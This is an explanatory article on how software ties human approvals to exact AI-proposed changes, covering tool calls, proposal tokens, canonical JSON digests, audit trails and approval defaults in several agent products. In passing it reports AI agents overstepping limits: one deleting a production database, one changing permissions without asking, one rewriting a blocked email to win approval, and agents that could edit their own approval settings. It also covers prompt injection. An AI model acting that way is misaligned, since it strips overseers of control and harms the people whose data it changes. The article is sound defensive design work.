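# Human confirmation of AI-proposed changes: approvals, proposal tokens and audit records

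## How an assistant's draft becomes a saved change

AI assistants in business software often draft edits to customer records, prepare payments and propose code merges. Many products save such a draft only after a person agrees to it. This agreement to one particular draft is called a confirmation. The software has to show the person the draft, hold it while they decide, save that same draft if they agree, and keep some record of what happened.

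### Tool calls

The language model inside an assistant only produces output and cannot change a database itself. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, which are functions that the developer's own program can run. A tool call is structured output in which the model names one of those functions and supplies its inputs, called arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends the model a request with the list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs the code, the application sends back the result, and the model writes its reply or makes further calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Anthropic's examples of actions that a model can describe but only a tool can perform include updating a record.

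Confirmation happens between the tool call and its execution. The program that receives the call can run it, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for building business agents, labels these outcomes Authorized, Denied and Needs Approval, and requires a trace of the proposal and the decision in every case. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, developers can mark a tool in the company's agent toolkit as requiring approval. The run then records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and the application can store the paused state and resume it once someone has approved or rejected the action. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but doesn't prescribe how to ask for confirmation.

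This arrangement usually can't cover tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, because they finish before the application sees anything to approve. An assistant can also bypass confirmation if it has another way to write to the data. To prevent this, Pimcore, a data and content management product, puts tools that propose a write and tools that write directly in separate permission groups, according to its *HITL Proposals* documentation. An agent with access only to the proposing tools cannot save a change unless a person clicks to confirm it.

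### An invented example

In an invented example, staff at a housing office use an assistant to maintain tenant records. A housing officer, user u-208, asks the assistant to lower a tenant's rent and explains why. The assistant reads record 4417, which is at version 12 (the number goes up with every saved edit), and drafts a change.

| Part of the draft | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Update tenant record |
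| Target | Record 4417, version 12 |
| Monthly rent | 612.00 to 540.00 |
| Note | "reduced after cancer diagnosis, daughter phoned" |

The draft is a proposal, and its payload is the action, the target and every value it would write. A wrong rent would cost somebody money until the office corrected it. The note is harder to put right because it contains health information about an identifiable tenant and a detail about a relative, in a free-text field that could hold anything. Every system that copies the payload also stores the note.

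### From request to record

An AI-proposed change passes through seven stages: request, proposal, display, decision, commit check, persistence and record. Products divide the work differently, but much the same order appears in unrelated projects. OntoCode's *AI changes require preview before apply*, a design decision for an editor of formal vocabularies, lists a structured proposal, validation, a preview, explicit approval, application of the change and an audit log entry. It gives the drawbacks as an extra step for the user and some delay on large proposals.

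When a user's request leaves something out, the model may fill the gap with something plausible. *User confirmation*, a help page from the automation company Workato, calls this "parameter hallucination". In one of its examples, a user mentions two ticket numbers and the assistant updates the wrong ticket. In another, an employee asks for leave from Monday and the assistant infers an end date. If u-208 had discussed two tenants in one conversation, record 4417 might belong to the wrong one. An email or document that the assistant reads may also contain instructions planted by an outsider, an attack known as prompt injection. Amazon Web Services' *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a safeguard against it.

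At the proposal stage, the software turns the tool call into a pending change. Pimcore checks the payload in a dry run, stores the validated version on its server under a generated identifier, and returns only the identifier to the model. The later save uses the stored payload because a model that copies complex data back out can invent or drop fields.

Software can also recognise a payload by its digest, a short fixed-length fingerprint that a hash function computes from data. The hash function SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or an entire database. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single figure in the rent in practice gives a different one, so a program can test whether two payloads match by comparing their digests. Nobody can run the function backwards to recover the note, but a person who guesses its exact wording can check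 the guess by computing its digest. Proposal tokens, the values that tie an approval to one exact change, can be built from stored identifiers or digests.

Next the software displays the proposal. Pimcore shows the current value on the left and the proposed value on the right, both taken from the stored payload, though the agent may still write the caption. This step goes wrong when the screen leaves out part of the payload, for instance when u-208 sees the two rent figures but not the note. Cloudflare's developer guide, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, recommends showing people all the arguments of an action. However, its sample code for a list of pending expenses sets every amount to 0, with a comment that the real value would come from the workflow. A developer who copied the code unchanged would be asking managers to approve expenses displayed as $0.

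Some systems let the user do more than approve or reject a proposed change. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval mechanisms, the agent toolkit LangChain lets the user edit an action's arguments before approving it. Pimcore lets the user describe what should change, and the agent then drafts a new proposal. In case nobody answers, Cloudflare advises developers to set a time limit after which the software escalates the request or rejects the action.

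Confirmation is weakest where it relies on the user's attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which too many prompts lead users to click "approve" by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. Designers respond by sorting actions into risk tiers. Careful reading is even harder when one command changes many records. According to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*, an assistant for customer records can create or update up to 15 records in a single command. It also matters who answers the prompt. Workato distinguishes confirmation by the user who made the request from a business approval by, say, a manager. The housing officer may be the right person to check that 540.00 is the intended figure but lack the authority to grant the reduction.

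A user may approve a change long after the assistant drafts it; a Cloudflare workflow can wait for months. By then a colleague may have edited record 4417, bringing it to version 13, or u-208 may have lost access to it. So just before saving, the system runs a commit check to test that a valid confirmation covers the change it is about to make. Pimcore rechecks permissions at this point and compares the record's modification date with the one it stored alongside the proposal. Salesforce's assistant does not check the user's permissions until the user confirms, so even a carefully reviewed change can fail after approval because the user lacks permission.

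An ordinary log entry cannot replace this check. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that a line reading "Alice approved" identifies neither the version she approved nor the policy in force. They also observe that a person who approved a code merge on GitHub typically held the login session that authorised it, whereas an agent may now hold that credential while the reviewer reads the changes elsewhere. Nothing then stops the agent from merging without approval. Their design gives the credential to a separate program that acts only after checking the approval. They tested parts of the design on synthetic plans and on 271,035 recorded traces from code review, translation and writing assistance, but have not yet compared it with an approval system in live use.

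Persistence is the step at which the software writes the change to the system that others rely on. Once saved, a wrong rent in the draft can reach the tenant's bill. A save can also stop halfway. Pimcore saves a batch of new objects one at a time, and a duplicate of a value that must be unique can stop the batch even after the advance checks have passed. Pimcore then reports the change set as partially applied and lists what it created. Code that runs automatically on every save may fill in further values, so even a successful save can contain values the approver never saw.

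The last step is to record the proposal, the decision and the outcome, and timing can also cause problems here. Cloudflare's sample code writes "approved" to an audit table and then releases the waiting workflow. A crash between those steps would leave an approval on file for an action that never took place. Reversing the order risks a saved change with no approval on file. Bindschaedler and colleagues write the approval first and, if the action fails, retry it under an identifier derived from the approval record, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. If an action goes through without a record, their design blocks further actions on the same target or asks for a fresh review.

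### The older audit trail

Organisations kept audit trails long before they had AI assistants. *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an audit trail as a series of records of computer events, each of which should generally give the time, user ID, program or command, and result. Sensitive applications might also keep "before" and "after" versions of a changed record, partly so managers could tell whether an error came from the user or the software.

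A user ID is much less informative when a model writes the change. The model drafts the content, a person approves it, and a program carries it out, often with that person's permissions, as in Salesforce's product. An entry stating that u-208 changed the rent on record 4417 to 540.00 would look the same whether the officer had typed the figure or approved a draft after a glance. An error can now be partly the system's and partly the user's, when the model drafts a wrong value and the person fails to notice.

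Current systems cannot distinguish a user's own action from an agent's action on that user's behalf, according to Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), a trade-press account of an OpenID Foundation white paper. The white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), calls for agents to have their own credentials, permissions and audit trails. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) still lists among its open questions how to handle delegated authority and how to bind an agent's identity to a human one.

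Separate accounts for agents would not fill every gap, because records of human decisions are often incomplete too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that common tools for managing machine-learning systems often do not record who approved a change, under what conditions and why. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that approvals, retries and error paths are often missing from agents' traces as well. They imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell a run with no policy block from an attempt to get around the policy.

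### What a confirmation is for

A confirmation step and its record can prevent a wrong change, show who authorised a change, and reveal how well the assistant drafts changes. Designers often treat these purposes as one, although each needs different information.

Prevention depends on what happens before the save. The person needs the full payload on screen to judge the values in it, and the software needs the payload until the change has gone through. A log helps only indirectly. NIST's handbook suggests that users are less likely to circumvent a security policy if they know the system records their actions.

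An auditor checks who authorised a change after the fact, and may not know the case. Nian and colleagues sharply distinguish this task from blocking harm at run time. An auditor who tests a rule such as "this tool requires prior user approval" can reach three verdicts: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. One missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains. For the rent reduction, the evidence must link u-208's approval to this exact change to record 4417, but the auditor does not necessarily have to read about the tenant's illness.

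Judging how well the assistant drafts requires many cases and, usually, their wording. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose pairing drafts with the human approvals or edits that followed, in a separate log that their commit check does not depend on. In their translation data, they examined 25,004 cases in which skipping review would have led to a different outcome from the recorded human decision. A keyword search could classify 13.8 per cent of them. Translators had smoothed clumsy phrasing in 1,768 cases, moved phrases in 1,531 and replaced terms in 145. Counts of approvals and rejections would not have revealed these kinds of edits. Even with the text, they treat disagreement as a proxy for the outcome of review rather than a measure of correctness. This is sensible because an officer who approves everything would make any assistant look accurate.

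The officer has to see the note on record 4417 before approving it, and an auditor may need proof that the note was part of what the officer approved. A developer who wants to stop the assistant from putting diagnoses into rent notes would need examples of the wording, but not the tenant's name.

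## What counts as a confirmation

A decision counts as a confirmation if it meets four conditions:

1. A person makes it.
2. The person decides before persistence, while the change is still a proposal.
3. The decision applies to one identified proposal, whose content stays fixed from then on.
4. The person can refuse, and a refusal stops the change.

If the housing office's system saved the new rent and then notified u-208, the officer could report a mistake but would not have confirmed anything. If the system did not record which draft the officer accepted, nobody could later show that the draft included the note. A dialog whose only button is "OK" fails the fourth condition, and so does one with a "Reject" button that has no effect on the waiting workflow.

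An officer who clicks "approve" without reading the note still meets the conditions for a confirmation, so a large number of confirmations is weak evidence that anyone checked the changes.

### Instructions, standing permission and later review

The officer's original request is not a confirmation, because no proposal existed when u-208 typed it. The model wrote the note afterwards and may have chosen the figure too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* adds that even a very capable model cannot supply context the user left out, and that a request can authorise more than the user meant. For example, someone who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions gives whoever wrote the file control of the agent.

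Standing permission also comes too early to count as a confirmation, because the user agrees to a class of actions before seeing most of them. A click on "always allow" usually confirms the action on the screen and permits later actions of the same kind. The user has confirmed only the action on the screen, so a log that lists u-208 as the approver of every later rent change would be wrong.

The permitted class can be much wider than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because an interpreter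 can run any code the agent gives it.

Such permissions also tend to accumulate. The survey found only two systems that offer any way to narrow them again: OpenClaw and the administrator policy in the code editor Cursor. According to the survey, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 because its configuration gave it write access to production systems during a development task.

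Reviewing a change after it takes effect is too late to count as confirmation, but it can be hard to say when a change takes effect. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes Claude Code's acceptEdits mode, in which the agent changes files in the working folder without asking and the user reads the differences later. If colleagues rely only on code that the team has merged into a shared repository, those edits are still drafts, and the decision to merge them can be the confirmation. When an assistant edits a live tenant record, the change takes effect immediately, so confirmation has to come before the edit.

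A saved change is not a proposal, even if the user can undo it. Undoing it would not correct the wrong rent on a bill already sent, or remove the note from any system that had copied it. Some products also lack an undo function. According to Tana's *Proposals and actions*, a help page for an office product that handles documents and meetings, users can view a document's past edits but cannot restore an earlier version.

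### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant has drafted the rent reduction and a new phone number for another tenant, and asks whether to go ahead. The officer types "yes", which could mean both changes or only the last one mentioned. If the model infers which, it has made part of the decision, and the reply fails the third condition. The software should ask again or give each draft its own button. Tana shows every change as a card attached to the chat message that produced it, and the user accepts or discards it there. "Yes, both" would be clearer, but a program would still have to match the words to two stored drafts, whereas a click on a card needs no interpretation.

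One click can confirm 23 changes if the software finalizes the list beforehand, identifies each change and lets the user remove any of them. An all-or-nothing choice makes it much harder to refuse a change, because the officer would have to give up 22 correct changes to stop one wrong rent. In Tana, the "Accept All" button appears only when the AI has finished generating its changes, which makes it harder for a late change to join a batch the user has already looked through. Tana also shows an extra warning if the batch would delete a space, because this permanently removes every document in it. The log should record the single click as 23 confirmations, so that an auditor who looks up record 4417 finds the decision about that record.

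Approval of a plan covers only what the plan spells out. A plan to "review the rents in Block C and correct any errors" contains no values, so approving it gives standing permission for one task. In Claude Code, a user who approves a plan can either let the agent continue in auto mode, where a second model reviews its actions, or decide on each edit individually. The user confirms the actual changes only with the second option. According to the survey, Devin, another coding agent, has one checkpoint for the plan and a separate one for the finished code.

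Plan approval in Claude Code also shows how a person can agree by accident. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but it approves the plan if the approval prompt is open. Anthropic advises users to press Esc first. If a user forgets, the software registers an approval the user never decided to give.

An officer who changes 540.00 to 560.00 in the draft and then accepts it has confirmed 560.00. The edited draft is now the proposal, so the system has to update its stored payload and digest to match. If the officer asks the assistant to make the correction instead, the officer has to decide again on the new draft, because the model may also have changed the note. Tana keeps each such revision as a separate version and lets the user choose which one to accept.

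The same reasoning applies to edits that software makes after the decision. In Claude Code's auto mode, a customer's script may change an action after Anthropic's server has reviewed it. Claude Code can then deny the action, because the server reviewed a different version.

Silence is not a confirmation, because nobody has decided anything. The sample timeout code in Cloudflare's guide raises an error if seven days pass without an approval. The guide's basic example, an expense workflow, omits this check and processes the expense after the wait. A developer who copies the basic example needs to make sure that the waiting function itself halts the workflow when time runs out.

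An office could still adopt a rule that a rent change takes effect unless somebody objects by Friday. This would be a standing permission with a right of veto. The log should record the rule that allowed the change and leave the approver field blank.

A second model that approves actions on the user's behalf fails the first condition. Such reviewers are now common in coding agents. Claude Code's auto mode sends actions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. In OpenAI's Codex, an optional reviewer agent answers the main agent's requests to go beyond its sandbox, the restricted area where it works. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this reviewer as replacing manual approval without changing the sandbox's limits.

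Whether a model reviews better than a person is a separate question. The survey argues that planted text that deceives the agent may also deceive the model reviewing it, and that neither model has the user's private context. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Both positions can be right, because they concern different mistakes. A classifier may well stop an assistant from sending the tenant file to an outside address, but it cannot check an amount against the 560.00 that the officer and the tenant agreed on by telephone.

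### Which actions need a confirmation

Developers usually require confirmation only for actions that seem risky. The simplest test is whether an action reads or writes data. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where scientists use AI agents to build and run computations on shared machines. The agents can read logs and search documentation without approval.

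Even a read-only lookup can send private data to an outside service in its arguments. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before sending them. It also requires applications to distrust a tool's annotations, which include claims about its behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. A developer cannot safely skip confirmation just because a tool's supplier calls it harmless.

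Another test is how hard the action would be to reverse. Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10 in a study of sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Tana always requires confirmation before an update or deletion but may approve some new documents automatically. This makes sense if the worst outcome is clutter, but new documents, like edited ones, can contain a diagnosis.

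Whether a change needs approval can also depend on where it will end up. PegasusAI Studio lets agents edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but requires approval for writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. Those other files include the agent's own configuration, and an agent that could edit it freely might remove the approval requirement. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode config*, Claude Code's classifier by default trusts only the working directory and the repository's configured remotes (the servers that hold copies of the code). It does not trust remotes added during the session. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows network traffic to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (*Running Codex safely*).

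The amount at stake matters most for payments, which Cloudflare lists among the operations that need oversight, along with deletions and external communications. The rent reduction in the example costs the office 72.00 a month, or 864.00 a year. A housing office might let officers confirm reductions of up to 50.00 a month and send larger ones to a manager.

The rent reduction could score too low on all four tests. It is a write, but it is internal, the amount is modest, and the officer can restore the old rent. A rule based on the type of action would not detect the diagnosis in the note. The office could require confirmation for every write to a free-text field about a person, but this would produce many prompts about harmless notes.

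RTBAS, an experimental system described in the survey, estimates the risk of each action separately and asks for approval only for those it rates as risky. In controlled experiments, it prevented every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2 per cent. None of the 21 commercial and open-source systems in the survey had adopted this approach, although Codex comes close by asking only about actions that would leave its sandbox.

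### Why the rule belongs in code

Instructing a model to "always ask before saving" does not prevent it from saving without asking, though it would probably comply most of the time. In *AI Assistant not asking me for confirmation prior to making updates?*, a thread on the software company Pega's user forum, a customer describes asking an assistant which permissions a type of case should have. The assistant changed the permissions without waiting for approval. Pega's staff replied that it should have asked first and that they could not reproduce the problem. The thread does not settle the cause, but it shows why the save should depend on a check outside the model. With such a check, if the assistant does not ask, the change remains a pending draft.

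Written instructions are nonetheless a common form of control. Of the 14 production systems with written policies in the survey, five rely at least partly on the model to obey them. Typically, users of Claude Code or Cursor list what the agent may do in a text file. A planted instruction in an email can contradict that file, and the model then has to choose between them. The survey calls this kind of control "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". It also found that ordinary users mostly get this weak protection, because stronger rules require configuration files or programming.

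Code can stop an action whatever the model writes. Cloudflare supports approval at three points: when an outside tool server requests input, when a workflow reaches a step that needs consent, and when code written by the model tries to call a tool. According to OpenAI, Codex combines an approval policy with a sandbox enforced by the operating system, so an agent that ignored the policy still could not write outside its permitted folders. In Claude Code, a user's "deny" rules block actions in every mode. An "ask" rule still prompts the user in auto mode, which lets an organisation keep human confirmation for selected actions while a classifier handles the rest.

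The check must also be somewhere the assistant cannot bypass it. The Model Context Protocol places the prompt in the application that the user sees, while the data may belong to a server run by someone else. Its specification states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. Under the specification, servers MUST validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but human approval is only recommended, as is asking for confirmation of "sensitive operations", a category that each application has to define for itself.

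A server that offers an "update record" tool may therefore receive calls that no person has seen. The protocol allows but does not require a server to pause a call and request more input, using a value called requestState to link the answer to the request. If the housing office's records are on such a server, the safest design is for the server to store each proposed change and apply it only after obtaining its own confirmation.

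### What products do by default

The survey examined 21 widely used coding, computer-use and business agents in April 2026, mainly through public documentation. Fifteen of them offered runtime approval, in which the agent pauses while a person decides. Sixteen let people limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write policies. The survey compares forms of runtime approval along six dimensions.

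| Dimension | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the user approves | One command, a batch, a plan, a file change, wider access |
| Granularity | How much one approval covers | One call, a whole plan, a whole session |
| Trigger | When the agent pauses | Every action, the edge of a sandbox, a high risk estimate, a dangerous pattern |
| Response options | What the user can answer | Allow or deny, "always allow", edit first, send feedback |
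| Fatigue mitigation | How the product reduces prompts | Remembered choices, sandboxes, approval of plans |
| Information shown | What the user sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a comparison of old and new |

The count of 15 overstates how many products obtain confirmations in the strict sense, because it includes approvals that cover a session or all later actions of the same type. The six dimensions also leave out whether the software ties an approval to an exact payload and whether a rejection takes effect.

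A product that can ask for approval may not do so by default. The next table compares default settings. The settings for Claude Code, Codex and Tana come from their makers' documentation, those for PegasusAI Studio from Thareja and colleagues, and those for ChatGPT from the survey.

| Product | Goes ahead without a person | Waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive sessions | Most actions, subject to a classifier | Actions under "ask" rules; further actions after repeated blocks |
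| Codex | Reading files; writing in the project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| ChatGPT Actions, April 2026 | No exceptions listed | Each call to an outside service |
| Tana | Meeting summaries; some new documents | Updates, deletions, writes to other services |
| PegasusAI Studio | Reading; edits in workflow and data folders | Other writes; every workflow submission |

Claude Code's default approval mode changed during 2026. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described a default in which every file write and shell command needed approval, and introduced auto mode as an option. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code editor sessions on every plan. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a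 row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

This change has made part of the survey out of date, since it stated that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. A Claude Code user who keeps the default settings may now finish a session without confirming any action. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and team plans.

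Some exceptions remain. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Sessions start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, although users can switch modes. From version 2.1.302, Claude Code also starts in Manual mode when a script or program runs it without a user present. Any action that needs approval then fails unless the developer has supplied a rule or function to approve it.

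According to OpenAI, Codex still sends approval prompts to the user by default, but only when the agent needs to leave the sandbox. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, lists the same defaults at the end of August and adds that the sandbox blocks network access. Edits to the user's project therefore go ahead without a confirmation, and a developer who wants one has to get it before merging the code.

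The ChatGPT entry is narrower than the others because it covers only Actions, which connect a customised version of ChatGPT to outside services. It describes a simple choice between allowing and denying a call to one of these services. The prompt gives little information about what the call will do.

Tana's documentation first states that the AI never changes a user's content without approval, but later lists exceptions. During meetings, the software automatically approves summaries and taglines, and it may do the same for new documents that the AI creates in the background.

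PegasusAI Studio has three settings. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes for the user to apply. At "approve", the default, it carries out changes but waits for consent in the cases shown in the table. It always needs consent to submit a workflow to the shared computers, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation.

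Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of action to autopilot, on the principle that "Autonomy must follow evidence". They plan to gather this evidence by recording, after a workflow fails, whether the user asked the assistant for help, whether a second run succeeded, and whether the user thought the assistant's suggestion had fixed the problem. When they published, they had no user feedback to analyse, and most of the system's users were its developers and close collaborators.

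## Proposal tokens: tying an approval to one exact change

When u-208 clicks "approve", the browser sends a request to the housing office's server. If the request contains only the officer's user ID and the word "approved", it doesn't identify which draft the officer meant. The server might select the newest one, which may not be the one on the officer's screen.

TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for an AI agent extension to the TYPO3 content management system, reports this flaw in one of the extension's screens. The screen sent back only the user's answer and an identifier for the agent's whole run, which can pause for approval more than once. Suppose two people have the same run open while it waits for approval to change a phone number. One approves, the agent continues, and the run pauses again for approval of a rent reduction. If the other person then clicks "approve" while their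 screen still shows the phone number change, they approve the rent reduction.

A proposal token prevents this, because the server issues it with one particular proposal and gets it back at confirmation. EU payment rules similarly tie the approval of an online payment to its amount and payee.

### Building a token

Many programs exchange payloads as JSON, a text format for structured data. The rent reduction could look like this:

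```
{
  "target": "4417",
  "version": 12,
  "action": "update_tenant",
  "changes": {
    "note": "reduced after cancer diagnosis, daughter phoned",
    "monthly_rent": "540.00"
  }
}
```

Another program might write the same payload with the fields in a different order or without the line breaks. The meaning would be the same, but SHA-256 works on bytes and would produce a different digest, so the server would reject a legitimate approval.

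A canonical form solves this by giving each payload exactly one spelling. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define one for JSON. A program removes the spaces and line breaks between elements, sorts the field names at every level, leaves lists in their original order, writes numbers and special characters in a fixed way, and encodes the result as UTF-8. The rent reduction becomes a single line:

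```
{"action":"update_tenant","changes":{"monthly_rent":"540.00","note":"reduced after cancer diagnosis, daughter phoned"},"target":"4417","version":12}
```

RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard. Its canonical form uses JavaScript's number format, which rounds after about 16 digits, so two very long amounts that differ only in their last digits can end up with the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing numbers that need more precision as text. The example stores its amount as text, "540.00", so the office's programs have to agree on two decimal places, because "540.0" would give a different digest.

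Accented letters can cause a similar mismatch. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, allows the "ë" in "Zoë" to be encoded as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two versions look identical on screen, but the canonical form preserves the difference, so their digests differ. A program that converts one version to the other between display and saving would therefore invalidate the approval.

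The canonical form also forbids duplicate field names within an object. Otherwise an attacker could include two values for the rent, and the officer's screen might show one while the database saved the other.

A server doesn't need a canonical form if it keeps the exact bytes it hashed and never rebuilds them. The form is useful when separate programs compute the digest, such as the page that displays a draft and the server that saves it. TYPO3 moved this computation into one component that both sides use, because if two versions came to differ, they would compare different things without anyone noticing.

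Developers also have to decide what to leave out of the digest. TYPO3 includes only the tool calls awaiting approval, because the conversation and various counters change in every round and would make every approval look out of date. *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit, describes the same problem with the wording of a question. The toolkit links each answer to the exact question the user saw. If the question includes a timestamp or a live rate, its wording changes each time, so the server keeps asking until the client gives up.

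A digest does not show who created a payload. Anyone who changes 540.00 to 450.00 can compute the digest of the altered version, because SHA-256 uses no secret. The server therefore has to store the original or protect the token with a secret key. A keyed digest, such as an HMAC, lets the server detect any change to a token it has sent out. It also prevents people without the key from testing guesses about the note against the digest.

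The content of the change is only part of what an approval depends on. The token also has to be tied to five other values:

| Value | In the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| User | u-208 | Another person confirms the draft |
| Target record | 4417 | The approval changes another tenant's rent |
| Record version | 12 | The save overwrites a colleague's later edit |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after drafting | Somebody approves a forgotten draft |
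| One-time random value | 128 random bits | Somebody guesses the token or uses it again |

The Python toolkit's default expiry time is ten minutes. ai-tool-guard, a TypeScript library for controlling tool calls, allows five minutes, according to its *Approval Workflows*. An officer who wants to phone the tenant before deciding may need longer. Even with a short expiry time, the version check is still needed, because a colleague can edit the record within a minute of the assistant's draft.

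*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed approval that also names the service it is meant for and includes a digest of the policy in force. If the housing office lowered officers' approval limit while a draft was pending, an approval given under the old policy would no longer be valid.

### Propose and confirm

The following pseudocode stores each draft on the server and uses a random identifier as its token:

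```
propose(user, record_id, changes):
    record  = load(record_id)
    payload = {action: "update_tenant", target: record_id,
               version: record.version, changes: changes}
    token   = random_128_bits()
    store(token, approver = user, payload = payload,
          expires = now + 10 minutes, state = "pending")
    return token

confirm(session, token, shown_digest, request_key):
    in one database transaction:
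        p = lock_proposal(token)
        if p is missing or p.approver != session.user:
            return 404 "unknown proposal"
        if sha256(canonical(p.payload)) != shown_digest:
            return 409 "draft changed", p.payload
        if p.state == "saved" and p.request_key == request_key:
            return 200 p.result
        if p.state != "pending":
            return 409 "already " + p.state
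        if now > p.expires:
            return 410 "expired"
        r = lock_record(p.payload.target)
        if not may_edit(session.user, r):
            return 403 "no permission"
        if r.version != p.payload.version:
            return 409 "record changed", r
        write(r, p.payload.changes)      # also raises the version
        p.state = "saved"
        p.request_key = request_key
        p.result = r.version
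        return 200 p.result
```

The page that displays the draft sends back `shown_digest`, the digest of the payload on the screen. It also creates a `request_key`, a random value for that click, and sends the same value again if it repeats the request. The confirmation request leaves out the rent and the note because the server saves the values it already has.

A "reject" function would run the same user and digest checks, then set the state to "rejected" so that a later confirmation fails. TYPO3 requires a digest for rejections too, because someone who rejects a draft without seeing it may reject the wrong one.

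### Five ways an approval can go wrong

In each of these cases, u-208 has approved the reduction to 540.00. The numbers are HTTP status codes, which the server sends to the browser to show how a request ended.

| Case | Server returns | Effect on record 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| The amount becomes 450.00 after approval | 409, with the altered draft for a new decision | None |
| A colleague's edit has created version 13 | 409, with the current record | The colleague's version stays |
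| Somebody uses the token a second time | 409, "already saved" | No second save |
| Another user, u-311, presents the token | 404, with no details | None |
| The save succeeds, the reply gets lost and the browser retries | 200, with the original result | One save in total |

An attacker who controls the browser's request cannot change the amount to 450.00, because the server ignores any values sent with the confirmation. If a fault or an intruder changes the stored payload, its digest no longer matches the one from the officer's screen. The office should then investigate, because an ordinary revision by the assistant would have produced a new proposal with its own token.

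A digest can also fail to match the approved change when the approver edits that change. This happens in ai-tool-guard, which computes its digest before asking for approval and merges the approver's edits afterwards. The library reports which fields the approver changed, so a developer can reconstruct what happened.

If the record has moved from version 12 to version 13, the server should show the officer the current record and let the assistant draft the change again. It should not replace 12 with 13 and carry on, because the colleague may already have lowered the rent or ended the tenancy. If the colleague only corrected a phone number, the officer has to give one unnecessary approval. A system could avoid some of these approvals by comparing only the fields in the draft, but it would then miss relevant changes elsewhere, such as a new household income.

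The check and the save also have to happen as one step. If the server checked the version and then saved separately, a colleague's edit could arrive in between. The pseudocode locks the record to prevent this. A database can also check and save in a single command that updates record 4417 only if its version is still 12.

If someone submits the token for the rent reduction a second time, the version check happens to stop it, because the first save moved the record to version 13. The check cannot stop a repeated payment or a duplicate new record, because neither has an earlier version to compare. The server therefore needs to record each token's use separately, and it must not accept the same token from two simultaneous requests.

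TYPO3 had an error of this kind because its main approval screen compared digests before the server had claimed the run for that approver. Another approver could claim the run first and let the agent continue, so that a different action was waiting by the time the slower request succeeded. TYPO3 now claims the run first, then checks the digest against what it has just loaded. If they differ, it releases the run so that the operator can review the current action.

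Developers disagree about whether a failed save should use up the approval. In the pseudocode, a failure cancels the whole transaction and the officer can try the same token again. *Agenra* (2026), a proposed language for controlling what agents may do, issues one-use permits for exact tool calls and treats a permit as used even if the call fails. Reusing the token is reasonable for a database edit, which either happens completely or not at all. But an email server may send a message and then report an error, so a retry could send it again. Using up the permit is safer in that case, although the user may have to approve again. The guarded-commit contract of Bindschaedler and colleagues covers such uncertain outcomes in more detail.

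*Agenra* also keeps permits separate from limits. An agent with a quota of one email cannot send a second, even if a person approves it. Similarly, u-208's confirmation would not override a cap on the number of rent reductions per month.

The other user, u-311, might obtain the token from a forwarded link or a log file. The server responds as if the proposal did not exist, so u-311 learns nothing about the tenant. The Python toolkit returns the same message for every failed check, "Invalid or expired requestState", and records the real reason in the server's log. This message reveals less to an attacker, but an honest officer can't tell from it whether the draft expired or the record changed. In the pseudocode, the server gives the reason only to the user who owns the proposal.

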